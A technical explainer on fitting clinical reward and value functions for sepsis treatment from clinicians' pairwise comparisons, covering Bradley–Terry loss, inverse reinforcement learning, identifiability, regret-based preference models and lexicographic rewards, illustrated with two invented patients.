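# Learning clinical value functions from clinicians' pairwise preferences over treatment trajectories

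## What is being learned, and why from comparisons

A clinical value function learned from preferences is a numerical score for how well a course of treatment went. Clinicians read pairs of patient records and say, for each pair, which patient's treatment went better. A statistical procedure then fits the score to their answers. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, requires such a score to train a program that recommends treatments. Medical records contain blood pressures, laboratory results, drug doses and, at the end, whether the patient lived, but no score for how well the treatment went.

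Much of the work is on sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, and uses MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital.

### Two patients over twelve hours

Patients A and B are invented examples of patients with sepsis. Patient A is 54 and has a kidney infection, and Patient B is 81 and has a perforated bowel. Both receive intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Their records include three measures taken every four hours, and higher values are worse on all three. The SOFA score adds up points for failing organs. Blood lactate (in mmol/L) rises when tissues run short of oxygen. NEWS2 is an early-warning score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs.

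| Hour | A: SOFA / lactate / NEWS2 | A: fluid and vasopressor, next 4 h | B: SOFA / lactate / NEWS2 | B: fluid and vasopressor, next 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 / 2.4 / 7 | 200 ml, 5 µg/kg | 12 / 6.0 / 13 | 1,500 ml, 45 µg/kg |
| 4 | 7 / 2.9 / 9 | 1,000 ml, 15 µg/kg | 11 / 5.0 / 12 | 500 ml, 30 µg/kg |
| 8 | 7 / 2.9 / 8 | 400 ml, 15 µg/kg | 10 / 4.0 / 10 | 100 ml, 12 µg/kg |
| 12 | 6 / 2.4 / 6 | | 9 / 3.5 / 9 | |
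| Outcome | goes home | | dies on day 9 | |

Patient A's doctors began cautiously and had to intensify treatment later. Patient B died even though the doctors treated aggressively from the start and tapered treatment as B improved.

A *state* is what the record holds about a patient at one time step. The table shows three numbers per state; *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used 48. It also reduced each four-hour *treatment* to a cell in a five-by-five grid of fluid and vasopressor levels, with level 0 for no drug and levels 1 to 4 for the quartiles of the doses patients received. The cut-offs between levels differ between datasets. With the cut-offs in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026), B's first treatment is at level 4 for both drugs, while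 A's is at level 2 for fluid and level 1 for vasopressor.

A *trajectory* is the whole time-ordered record of states and treatments, and a *segment* is a short stretch of one. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to a treatment. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) compares a policy to a clinical protocol that can take more of the patient's details into account.

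A *reward function* gives a number to each time step, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers from some step *t* to the end of the trajectory, *T*:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Tan and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward 72 hours away (18 steps) keeps about 83% of its weight. The *value function* gives the expected return from a given state onward under a stated policy. For B at hour 0 under the hospital's usual care, the value is the average of the individual returns of all patients who arrive as B did and get that care.

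The literature often fails to distinguish between a severity score, a utility function and a reward. A severity score describes one state. At hour 12, B's SOFA score of 9 against A's 6 means that B's organs are in worse condition, but the score doesn't determine how much worse, or how much extra treatment a one-point fall would justify. A utility function ranks whole outcomes, such as going home well, going home on dialysis, or dying, and it applies once. A reward applies at every step, and its designer has to make sure that the total reward for each trajectory puts the trajectories in the right order.

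### Rewards written by hand

The simplest reward is a constant at the end and zero everywhere else. Liu and colleagues reviewed a study on blood glucose that gave +100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death, and one on the choice of medication that gave +15 and −15 at hospital discharge. The ventilation algorithm of Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, also gave −100 for death within 90 days. The size of the constant doesn't matter as long as nothing else is added to the sum. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that such rewards are simple and hard to misspecify. But because they are sparse, an algorithm needs more data, and estimates of a policy's value vary more. They also miss differences between patients with the same final outcome, and any improvement along the way. All three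 of B's treatments end in the same −15, though B improved after each of them, and a survivor who leaves on a ventilator gets the same reward as one who walks out.

Raghu and colleagues therefore added a reward for each interim step:

$$r = C_0\,\mathbb{1}(\text{SOFA unchanged and above } 0) + C_1\,\Delta\text{SOFA} + C_2 \tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

Here Δ is the change over four hours, 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the constants are −0.025, −0.125 and −2. The hyperbolic tangent caps the effect of large swings in lactate. The final reward is +15 or −15. A's three interim rewards are −1.05, −0.03 and +1.05, which sum to −0.03. B's are +1.65, +1.65 and +1.05, which sum to +4.35. On the interim rewards alone, B's treatment went much better. Adding the final reward, without discounting, brings A's total to +14.98 and B's to −10.65.

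The formula reflects choices that few clinicians would recognise as theirs. A fall of 1 mmol/L in lactate adds 1.52 to the reward and a fall of one SOFA point adds 0.125, so the lactate change is worth about twelve SOFA points. Raghu and colleagues tried several constants and chose these to keep the interim rewards from outweighing the final one. A's bad spell between hours 4 and 8 almost disappears from the sum because the later recovery cancels it. SOFA also depends partly on treatment. Its cardiovascular part includes vasopressor dose, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a doctor can lower the score just by turning the drug down. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still uses the formula and the ±15, and adds a penalty of 10 for breaking a sepsis guideline.

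A third kind of reward is based on an early-warning score, NEWS2. In the version that Tan and colleagues used as a baseline, the reward at each step is the negative of the next NEWS2 divided by 20, except at the last step, where it is −1 for death or 0 for survival. After two steps, A's total is −0.85 and B's is −1.10. This reverses the ranking given by the SOFA–lactate formula, because NEWS2 measures how ill a patient is and B arrived more ill. NEWS2 also omits lactate and vasopressor dose, so a blood pressure counts as normal even if only a heavy vasopressor infusion maintains it. A more serious problem is that the penalties accumulate over time, so a patient who survives can have a lower return than one who dies early. A patient who survives after 72 hours at a steady NEWS2 of 8 has an undiscounted return of −6.8, while one who dies at hour 12 after a steady 15 has a return of −2.5.

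Many designs combine interim and final rewards, an approach *medR* (2026) treats as the state of the art in manual design. Someone must then choose how to weight the two. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice matters. They trained 69,120 models on 1,118 intensive-care admissions for Covid-19, using six weightings of interim against final reward, and estimated from the recorded data how the resulting policies would have performed. Of the 17,182 policies that at first looked good, 44% looked suboptimal once the researchers varied the weighting used to judge them.

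### Inferring the reward from what clinicians did

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded treatments, so nobody has to write one down. It searches for a reward function under which those treatments would have been the best available, or nearly so. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez give a good reason for inferring the reward in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*: people list their goals incompletely. An intensivist asked about vasopressors will mention raising blood pressure but may forget to mention keeping the dose low.

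The study covered 16,502 patients. The algorithm repeatedly simulates treatment under its current policy, trains a classifier to tell the simulated decisions from the clinicians' real ones, and updates the policy using the classifier's output as the new reward. To make the rewards easier to interpret, the researchers split five measurements into low, medium and high ranges and gave a reward to each of the 243 combinations. A practising intensivist who inspected these rewards agreed with the extremes, where high blood pressure and good urine output scored well, but the middle of the scale made less sense to him. In places, the rewards penalised creatinine, a marker of kidney function, more heavily than blood pressure, although fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine. The policy matched the clinicians' choice among 25 dose combinations 64% of the time, compared with 74% for plain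 imitation, which uses no reward.

A deeper difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez observe that adding 1 to every reward changes no decision. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) gives a less trivial example. It takes a reward with seven components, based on one hospital's rules for taking patients off a ventilator, and infers the seven weights from clinicians' decisions. The inferred weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, and the resulting policy matched 53.9% of clinicians' actions. Three random sets of weights matched only 14% to 24%, so the records do rule out some rewards. But seven equal weights matched 53.5%, so the records give little support to Yu and colleagues' conclusion that doctors prioritise physiological stability and time on the ventilator over the other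 factors.

Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the recorded decisions were nearly optimal, which *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists among the method's premises. A's doctors gave 200 ml in the first four hours. If that was a mistake, the method will still try to fit a reward that makes 200 ml a good choice.

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) tried to clean the data before inferring a final reward. They inferred one reward from all the trajectories of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and another from those of 6,224 patients with sepsis. In each group, they scored each trajectory by how far its treatments fell short of the best ones under that reward, dropped the worst half, and inferred the reward again. In the low-blood-pressure group, the shortfall was larger for Black patients than for white patients;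 the sepsis group showed no significant demographic differences in shortfall. Whether a trajectory was dropped had no detectable link with death in hospital in either group (p = 0.29 and p = 0.51). Death is a crude measure of care, so the pruning may have removed errors that did not affect whether patients died, but it may also have removed harmless departures from custom. The method judges treatments against what most clinicians in the data did, so it cannot find a mistake that most of them share.

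Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, relax the assumption more directly by estimating how often clinicians choose the best treatment. Suppose a patient's utility is ω*Y* + (1 − ω)*Z*, where *Y* and *Z* are two outcomes and ω is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. Regression models predict both outcomes under each of two treatments, so any value of ω implies a best treatment for every patient. The method assumes that clinicians choose the treatment that is best under the true ω with some probability ρ, which may vary from patient to patient. It tries many values of ω and keeps the pair of ω and ρ that makes the recorded choices most probable. In simulations with 500 patients and clinicians who chose the best treatment only 60% of the time, the estimate of ω averaged 0.23, when the true value was 0.25.

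The method performed less well on real data. Luckett and colleagues applied it to antidepressants in bipolar disorder, where a drug that relieves depression can trigger mania, and estimated ρ at about 0.40, below the 0.50 expected from choosing between two treatments at random. One possible explanation is that, when ρ is the same for all patients, the likelihood is equal for an ω that clinicians followed 40% of the time and one they followed 60% of the time, so the procedure can select a utility that clinicians were acting against. In a second analysis, with side effects in place of mania, the estimate of ω was 0.80 with a constant ρ and 0.03 with a ρ that could vary. The method also handles only a single decision between two treatments, whereas A and B each had three decisions with 25 options each.

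### Asking which went better

Learning from comparisons does not require assuming that the treating doctors were right. A clinician reads the records of A and B and answers that A's treatment went better, that B's did, or that they tie. Even if both went badly, the answer is still informative because it ranks one bad course above another. Tan and colleagues describe the ability to learn a reward from imperfect care as the main advantage of preferences over inverse reinforcement learning.

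The other usual argument for comparisons is that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. This is plausible, but the clinical studies mostly assume it. Tan and colleagues derived their comparisons from discharge summaries and did not test it. The three clinicians who graded some of those summaries from 1 to 5 agreed closely, so clinicians can give a coarse grade to a whole hospital stay. Specifying the SOFA–lactate formula is much harder, because it requires an exchange rate between lactate and organ failure that holds at every four-hour step. With comparisons, clinicians don't have to set that rate themselves. It is instead estimated by fitting a model, commonly the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depends on the difference between their scores.

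Learning from comparisons still assumes some competence, but in the clinicians who judge the records rather than those who treated the patients. Their task is not trivial, because a judge who looks at how the two patients ended up will choose A, while one who looks at the twelve hours of treatment may well choose B.

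## Fitting a reward function to pairwise choices

The Bradley–Terry model connects a clinician's answer about Patients A and B to the rewards through the return. If a reward function gives the trajectories returns of $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that the clinician prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\alpha R_A}}{e^{\alpha R_A}+e^{\alpha R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(R_A-R_B)}}$$

The sensitivity parameter α controls how closely the clinician's answers follow the returns. At α = 0, the clinician is equally likely to choose either trajectory. As α grows, the clinician almost always chooses the one with the higher return. With returns of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the clinician prefers A with probability 73% at α = 1 and 88% at α = 2. The randomness can represent one clinician's inconsistency or disagreement within a group, as Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar point out in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered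 Rewards from Preferences* (2022).

### The loss and its gradient

Fitting means finding the reward function that makes the collected answers as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum:

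$$L = -\sum_i \big[\mu_i \ln P(A_i \succ B_i) + (1-\mu_i)\ln P(B_i \succ A_i)\big]$$

Here μ is 1 if the clinician chose A, 0 if B, and ½ for a tie. The formula is the cross-entropy loss. When the model gives A a 73% probability of being chosen, choosing A adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing B adds 1.31. With a model that always assigns 50%, each answer adds 0.69.

The simplest reward is linear: each step's reward is a weighted sum of features. A trajectory's return is then the same weights applied to the feature totals, *X*. For a single answer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights *w* is

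$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\alpha\,(1-P)\,(X_{\text{preferred}} - X_{\text{other}})$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the answer the clinician actually chose. A step against the gradient raises the weight of whatever the preferred trajectory had more of and lowers the weight of whatever the other had more of. The factor 1 − *P* sets the size of the step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as largest for pairs with similar scores, but at equal scores it is only 0.5. It approaches 1 for pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way round. A careless answer on an obvious pair therefore pulls the weights harder than a careless answer on a close one.

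This example uses two features for the patients in the previous section: the fall in lactate over each step, and whether the step ended with a NEWS2 of 8 or less. A's lactate ends where it began, and two of A's three steps end with a NEWS2 of 8 or less. B's lactate falls by 2.5 in total, and none of B's steps end with a NEWS2 of 8 or less. Starting weights of 0.4 for lactate and 1.0 for NEWS2 give the returns of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. If the clinician says that B's treatment went better, 1 − *P* is 0.73, because the model gave that answer a probability of 27%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the lactate weight rises by 0.1 × 0.73 × 2.5 = 0.18 and the NEWS2 weight falls by 0.1 × 0.73 × 2 = 0.15.

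| | Lactate weight | NEWS2 weight | Return of A | Return of B | Probability of "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 27% |
| After one step | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 44% |
| After two steps | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 1.81 | 58% |

If the clinician had chosen A instead, the first step would have moved the weights by only 0.07 and 0.05, in the other direction.

We can't tell from a single answer whether the clinician cared about lactate or gave NEWS2 little weight. Distinguishing the two requires answers on other pairs. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, if the reward is linear and judges also report how strongly they prefer one trajectory, roughly one more comparison than there are features can suffice in principle. In practice, nobody knows whether the reward is linear or which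 pairs to pick, and many more comparisons are needed.

### What the answers leave open

Returns of 102 and 101 give the same 73% preference probability as returns of 2 and 1, so the comparisons cannot determine the zero point. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) states this limit for trajectory rewards in general. A positive learned return therefore does not mean that the treatment went well.

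The choices don't determine the scale of the reward either. Doubling both returns has the same effect as doubling α, because only the product of α and the difference enters the formula. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses this as the first step of its proof about what can be learned from several experts' answers. Most people who fit such models set α to 1. As with the hand-written rewards for survival and death, the scale matters only once someone adds another term, such as a penalty for drug costs, because the size of that penalty is meaningful only relative to the scale of the other rewards.

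A comparison of whole trajectories also leaves open how the return divides among the steps. Under the starting weights, B's three steps earned 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Rewards of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 add up to the same 1.0, though they make the first treatment look seven times as good as the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this freedom goes. Choose any function Φ of the patient's state and change each reward to

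$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the current state, *a* the treatment and *s′* the next state. When the rewards are summed with discounting, each Φ cancels against the next, except at the two ends. If Φ is zero at the end of every trajectory and has one fixed value at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount and every comparison comes out as before. This change is called potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping of this kind, and up to the rewards of steps that no patient could reach. If judges also compare fragments of any length, down to single steps, potential shaping drops out and only impossible steps remain undetermined.

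Someone who only wants a policy can ignore potential shaping because it never changes which policies are optimal, but it matters if the reward at hour 4 is read as the clinicians' opinion of the treatment at that hour. The theorems also assume that the comparisons cover every possible trajectory, and hospital records don't contain them all. If no doctor ever gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the reward for doing so depends on the form of the fitted function rather than on the clinicians' choices.

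A judge's errors can help in fitting a reward function. If errors are more common on pairs with close returns, their frequency indicates how far apart the returns are, whereas perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example that carries over to medicine. Suppose a risky drug is equally likely to lead to a recovery or to a serious harm worth −10, and withholding it is worth 0. A doctor should give the drug if the recovery is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. Consistent judges rank recovery above no drug and no drug above harm in both cases, so their choices don't reveal whether to give the drug.

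*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model for language models only has to rank responses correctly, so other methods can replace Bradley–Terry. Ranking is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but choosing between treatments with uncertain results also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. Bradley–Terry does estimate these differences, but Skalse and colleagues warn that the estimates depend heavily on the exact form of the noise in the choices. If clinicians err because they are tired, and not because two cases are close in value, the fitted differences are artefacts.

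### Why a long stay can beat a quick recovery

Without a fixed zero point, the fitted reward can misrank trajectories that differ in length. Suppose judges compare only segments of equal length, and the fitted reward is 0.1 for every four-hour step plus 2 for going home. A patient who goes home after two days (12 steps) has a return of 3.2, while one who goes home after ten days has 8.0 and one who dies on day ten still has 6.0. A program trained on this reward would learn to prolong the stay.

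Subtracting 0.2 from every step leaves all comparisons between trajectories of equal length unchanged and makes the three returns 0.8, −4.0 and −6.0. The quick recovery now ranks first, but a patient who dies after twelve hours has a return of −0.3, which is higher than that of the patient who goes home after ten days. The reward based on NEWS2 has the same defect.

Knox and colleagues ran into the problem in experiments with simple grid worlds, where a program moves from cell to cell towards a goal. A reward of −1 per move makes the program hurry to the goal and a reward of +1 makes it avoid the goal forever, but comparisons of equal-length segments fit both equally well. Their remedy adds steps with a fixed reward of zero to the end of each finished trajectory and includes these steps in the compared segments, so that the constant can be set relative to that zero. In *Learning Optimal Advantage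 from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the remedy in 30 random grid worlds and found that it moved the fitted values towards the correct zero point, but not all the way. In a hospital version, every patient's record would be extended to, say, day 28. Death and discharge would both be followed by zeros, so the reward at the moment of leaving would have to account for the whole difference between them.

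### Margins, ties and trees

Margin ranking requires only that the preferred trajectory score higher by at least a minimum gap δ, without modeling the probability of the choice. The loss is zero once the gap is reached. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the usual fixes for Bradley–Terry. It suits comparisons whose direction is reliable but whose frequency carries no information, such as those a computer generates from a severity rule.

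Ties need more care, because Bradley–Terry itself has no place for them. Counting a tie as half an answer each way, as the loss above does, pulls the two returns together. A fuller treatment gives the tie its own probability. In the version that *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) uses for judges who compare rates of abuse between city wards, one item has to beat the other by a threshold δ:

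$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B+\delta}}$$

The probability of a tie is one minus the sum of the two win probabilities. With returns of 2.0 and 1.0 and δ = 0.5, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 18%, and 20% are ties. With equal returns, the share of ties rises to 24%. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a study of video generation, reports that plain Bradley–Terry often gives tied pairs sizeable score differences, while a loss with ties keeps those differences near zero. Such a loss is useful for clinicians' preferences whenever "equally good" is a common and considered answer. "I can't tell" is a different answer, and Knox and colleagues excluded such responses from their data.

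The reward function itself can take any form that produces a number. Neural networks are the usual choice, but a clinician can't check one by reading it. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, fit a decision tree instead, in four stages:

1. Estimate one return per trajectory with Bradley–Terry, ignoring what happened inside it.
2. Spread each return evenly over the trajectory's steps, and give each leaf of the tree the average share of the steps that fall into it.
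3. Grow the tree by adding, each time, the split that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons.
4. Prune splits that don't earn their place.

Suppose stage 1 gives B a return of 2.0 and A a return of 1.0. Dividing each return equally among the trajectory's three steps gives 0.67 per step for B and 0.33 for A. A split on whether lactate fell by at least 0.5 puts all of B's steps and one of A's in the first leaf, where the average is 0.58, and A's other two steps in the second, where it is 0.33. This readable rule gives B a return of 1.75 and A a return of 1.25.

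Bewley and colleagues tried this on three simulated aircraft-handling tasks and found that trees of about 20 leaves were broadly competitive with neural networks. However, the even spreading in stage 2 is crude, because a harmful dose in the middle of an otherwise good trajectory gets the same share as the treatments that rescued the patient. Only many other trajectories with the same dose can correct this.

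### When one goal comes before another

All these methods add all the measures up into one number, so a large enough gain on one measure can always make up for a loss on another. Clinicians don't always reason that way. A cancer specialist may rule out any treatment course in which the patient's white blood cell count falls too low, and compare tumour sizes only among the rest.

Hüyük and colleagues built a method for such judgements, called LORI. It learns several reward functions in order of priority, and a lesser goal counts only when the judge is indifferent on the greater one. For each goal *i*, A is significantly better than B with probability

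$$P(A \succ_i B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(A)-r_i(B)-\varepsilon_i)}}$$

where $r_i$ scores a whole trajectory and $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference that the judge regards as negligible. The probability that B is significantly better has the same form, and the remainder is the probability of indifference. With two goals, the clinician prefers A if A is significantly better on the first, or if the first makes no difference and A is significantly better on the second:

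$$P(A \succ B) = P(A \succ_1 B) + P(A \equiv_1 B)\,P(A \succ_2 B)$$

The method fits the scores and the thresholds together by gradient descent, and learns the order of the goals in the process. It can also represent circular preferences, which a single return can't. For example, treatment course A may be slightly worse than B on the main goal but better on the lesser one, and B may compare with C in the same way. A judge may then prefer A to B and B to C. But the difference between A and C on the main goal can be large enough to determine the choice, in which case the judge prefers C to A.

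In the simulated cancer experiment, a policy chose at each of 20 time steps whether to give chemotherapy, which reduced both the tumour and the white-cell count. The main goal was to keep the average white-cell count at 5 or above, and the secondary goal was to keep the tumour small. Simulated clinicians followed the best policy half the time and chose at random otherwise. Hüyük and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from 1,000 of these clinicians' trajectories and had a computer label each pair using the two-goal model. They compared LORI with T-REX, which fits a single reward to the same comparisons, and with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses only the recorded treatments.

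| Method | Correct predictions on 1,000 new pairs | Resulting policy preferred to the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 88.1% | 65.6% |
| T-REX (one reward) | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| LORI (two ordered rewards) | 92.4% | 71.5% |
| True best policy | | 75.1% |

LORI's advantage is smaller than it looks because its own formula produced the labels. Its results also varied more over the five repetitions. Its policy beat T-REX's 68.9% of the time, give or take 15 points. When a single reward generated the labels, LORI still came first, but by a smaller margin.

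The transplant experiment used real decisions about donor livers in the United States. Hüyük and colleagues took 4,070 patients on the 2019 waiting list and 3,942 livers, and treated each allocation as a preference for the recipient over everyone else who was waiting. This gave 2,450,718 comparisons. They estimated each patient's benefit, as the extra days of life from the transplant, and need, from the days the patient would survive without one. The single reward fitted by T-REX was 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need, so one day of need is always worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI found

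$$r_1 = 0.0001 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0139 \times \text{need}, \qquad r_2 = 0.0562 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0002 \times \text{need}$$

with thresholds of 0.89 and 1.88. Need comes first and benefit decides among patients with similar need. Dividing 0.89 by 0.0139 gives about 65 days, and Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no benefit can outweigh a larger difference in need. That is stronger than their formula supports. At 65 days the patient with greater need is the likelier choice only by a hair over 50% if the benefit is all on the other side; at 200 days the figure is about 87%. The order of the two goals does fit American practice, which offers livers to the sickest patients first and lets their doctors decline an organ in the hope of a better one. But these are comparisons between patients competing for an organ, and no one was asked to judge how well a treatment had gone.

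LORI suits problems in which clinicians can name a minimum standard that they won't trade away. It is harder to fit and use, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single return. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends comparisons to several goals, with four possible answers, and proves that the likelihood for such answers always has a shape that lets a search settle at a local optimum, which is a further drawback.

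### Summed reward or regret

Everything so far assumes that a judge compares the rewards inside the two segments. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while a second car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward, so the first has the higher total reward, yet most people would prefer the second.

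They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the expected return from state *s* under the best policy, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) the expected return if the doctor gives treatment *a* now and follows the best policy afterwards. Then

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each term in the regret is zero for a best treatment and positive for any other. The rival model replaces the return in the Bradley–Terry formula with the negative of the regret. If transitions are deterministic, the regret simplifies to the value at the start of the segment minus the sum of the segment's rewards and the value at its end.

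The two models can make opposite predictions for Patients A and B. Let the rewards over the twelve hours again be 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. Suppose that A's value fell from 9.0 at hour 0 to 6.0 at hour 12, while B's fell from 3.0 to 2.0. A's regret is 9.0 − (2.0 + 6.0) = 1.0, and B's is 3.0 − (1.0 + 2.0) = 0. The summed-reward model predicts that 73% of answers favour A, while the regret model predicts that 73% favour B, because regret depends on where each patient started. When chance affects outcomes, regret also excludes the effect of luck, so B's death on day 9 wouldn't count against a treatment that was the best available at the time.

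Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online. The subjects learned a game in which a van drives across a ten-by-ten grid, earning 50 dollars at its destination, losing 50 if it hits a sheep, and paying for each move. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences remained. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss, which correspond to probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for a typical answer. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither model explained most of the variation in them.

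Knox and colleagues then fitted a reward function with each preference model. With small sets of answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With large sets, both models always did, but only after the researchers had collected extra pairs chosen to help the summed-reward model. Without these pairs, that model did worse than random driving. In later experiments, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues again found that untrained subjects' answers were closer to the regret model. They also found that the wording of the question can shift those answers somewhat.

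None of these subjects was a clinician, and all of them knew the rules and rewards. The regret model assumes that a judge can recognise the best decision, which is already hard in a grid world and is often disputed in sepsis. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) raise this objection in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. If a judge wrongly believes that large volumes of fluid save lives, a reward function fitted on the assumption that the judge's beliefs are correct will reward fluid for its own sake. Their alternative scores a segment by its rewards plus the value that the judge *expects* from the final state, and fits the two parts separately. Mistaken beliefs then affect the expected value but not the reward. They prove that this recovers the judge's goals under two assumptions about how preferences over segments relate to preferences over whole futures. However, the score doesn't subtract the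 value of the patient's starting state, so with patients as different as A and B it would favour A.

Much applied work still fits summed reward. In 2023, Knox and colleagues examined what this produces if people actually judge by regret. The fitted function then approximates the optimal advantage, *Q*\* − *V*\*, rather than the reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best treatment in each state and negative for the rest. A policy that maximises it exactly is also optimal for the true reward. Errors in the fit can bring back the length problem, because if the fitted values around a loop of states have a positive total, a policy can repeat the loop forever and never finish. In 1,080 simulated runs, the sign of that total correctly predicted 73 of the 75 cases in which treating the function as a reward changed performance.

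Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a policy trained on a fitted reward can do badly under the true one. They assume that judges look ahead and that the true reward depends only on the state. When such judges compare single steps from the same state, the fitted "reward" equals the value of the state plus a constant. In their example, an intermediate state has a reward of −1 per step but leads to a large prize, and whoever takes the prize has to wait a long time for another chance. The intermediate state therefore has a high value, and the trained policy stays there permanently, which gives the worst possible result under the true reward. The advantage function avoids this problem because it subtracts the value a state already had, so the policy gains nothing by staying there. A clinical counterpart would be normal blood pressure,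 which judges prefer because it usually precedes recovery. A policy rewarded for every hour of normal pressure might keep a patient on vasopressors instead of weaning them off.

### From the reward to a value function

Once the reward is fixed, computing the value function needs no further answers from clinicians. It needs an estimate of how patients move between states under each treatment, which researchers can count or model from the records. For a policy π, the value of a state satisfies the Bellman equation

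$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\big]$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives treatment *a* in state *s*, and *p* is the probability of each next state. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over treatments and next states. Replacing the average over treatments with the maximum gives the value under the best policy. Value iteration, the method Knox and colleagues used, starts with all values at zero and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

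In a simple example, a patient is either unstable or recovered, and the fitted reward is 1 for recovering, −0.1 for each step that leaves them unstable, and nothing after recovery. An unstable patient has a 50% chance of recovering at each step under treatment X and a 30% chance under treatment Y. In the first round of value iteration, X is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and Y is worth 0.23, so the unstable state takes the higher value, 0.45. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the next two rounds give 0.67 and 0.78, and the value settles at 0.89. If doctors choose X and Y equally often, the value under usual care is 0.84. The term "clinical value function" may refer to either the 0.89 or the 0.84, since both are values computed from the same fitted reward.

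## Choosing the judges, the cases and the question

Fitting a value function starts with a set of comparisons. Whoever collects them decides who the judges are, what they see, which pairs they compare and what to ask about each pair.

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web found no study that trained a reward function on practising clinicians' pairwise comparisons of real treatment trajectories. The searches were not exhaustive and may have missed one. Xu, Kamra and Liu write in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians' preferences are easy to obtain, but they used a computer rule to produce the labels in their own experiments. Tan and colleagues took their labels from discharge summaries, and Hüyük and colleagues generated their cancer labels with a formula. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* describes preference-based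 work on treatment as mainly simulation.

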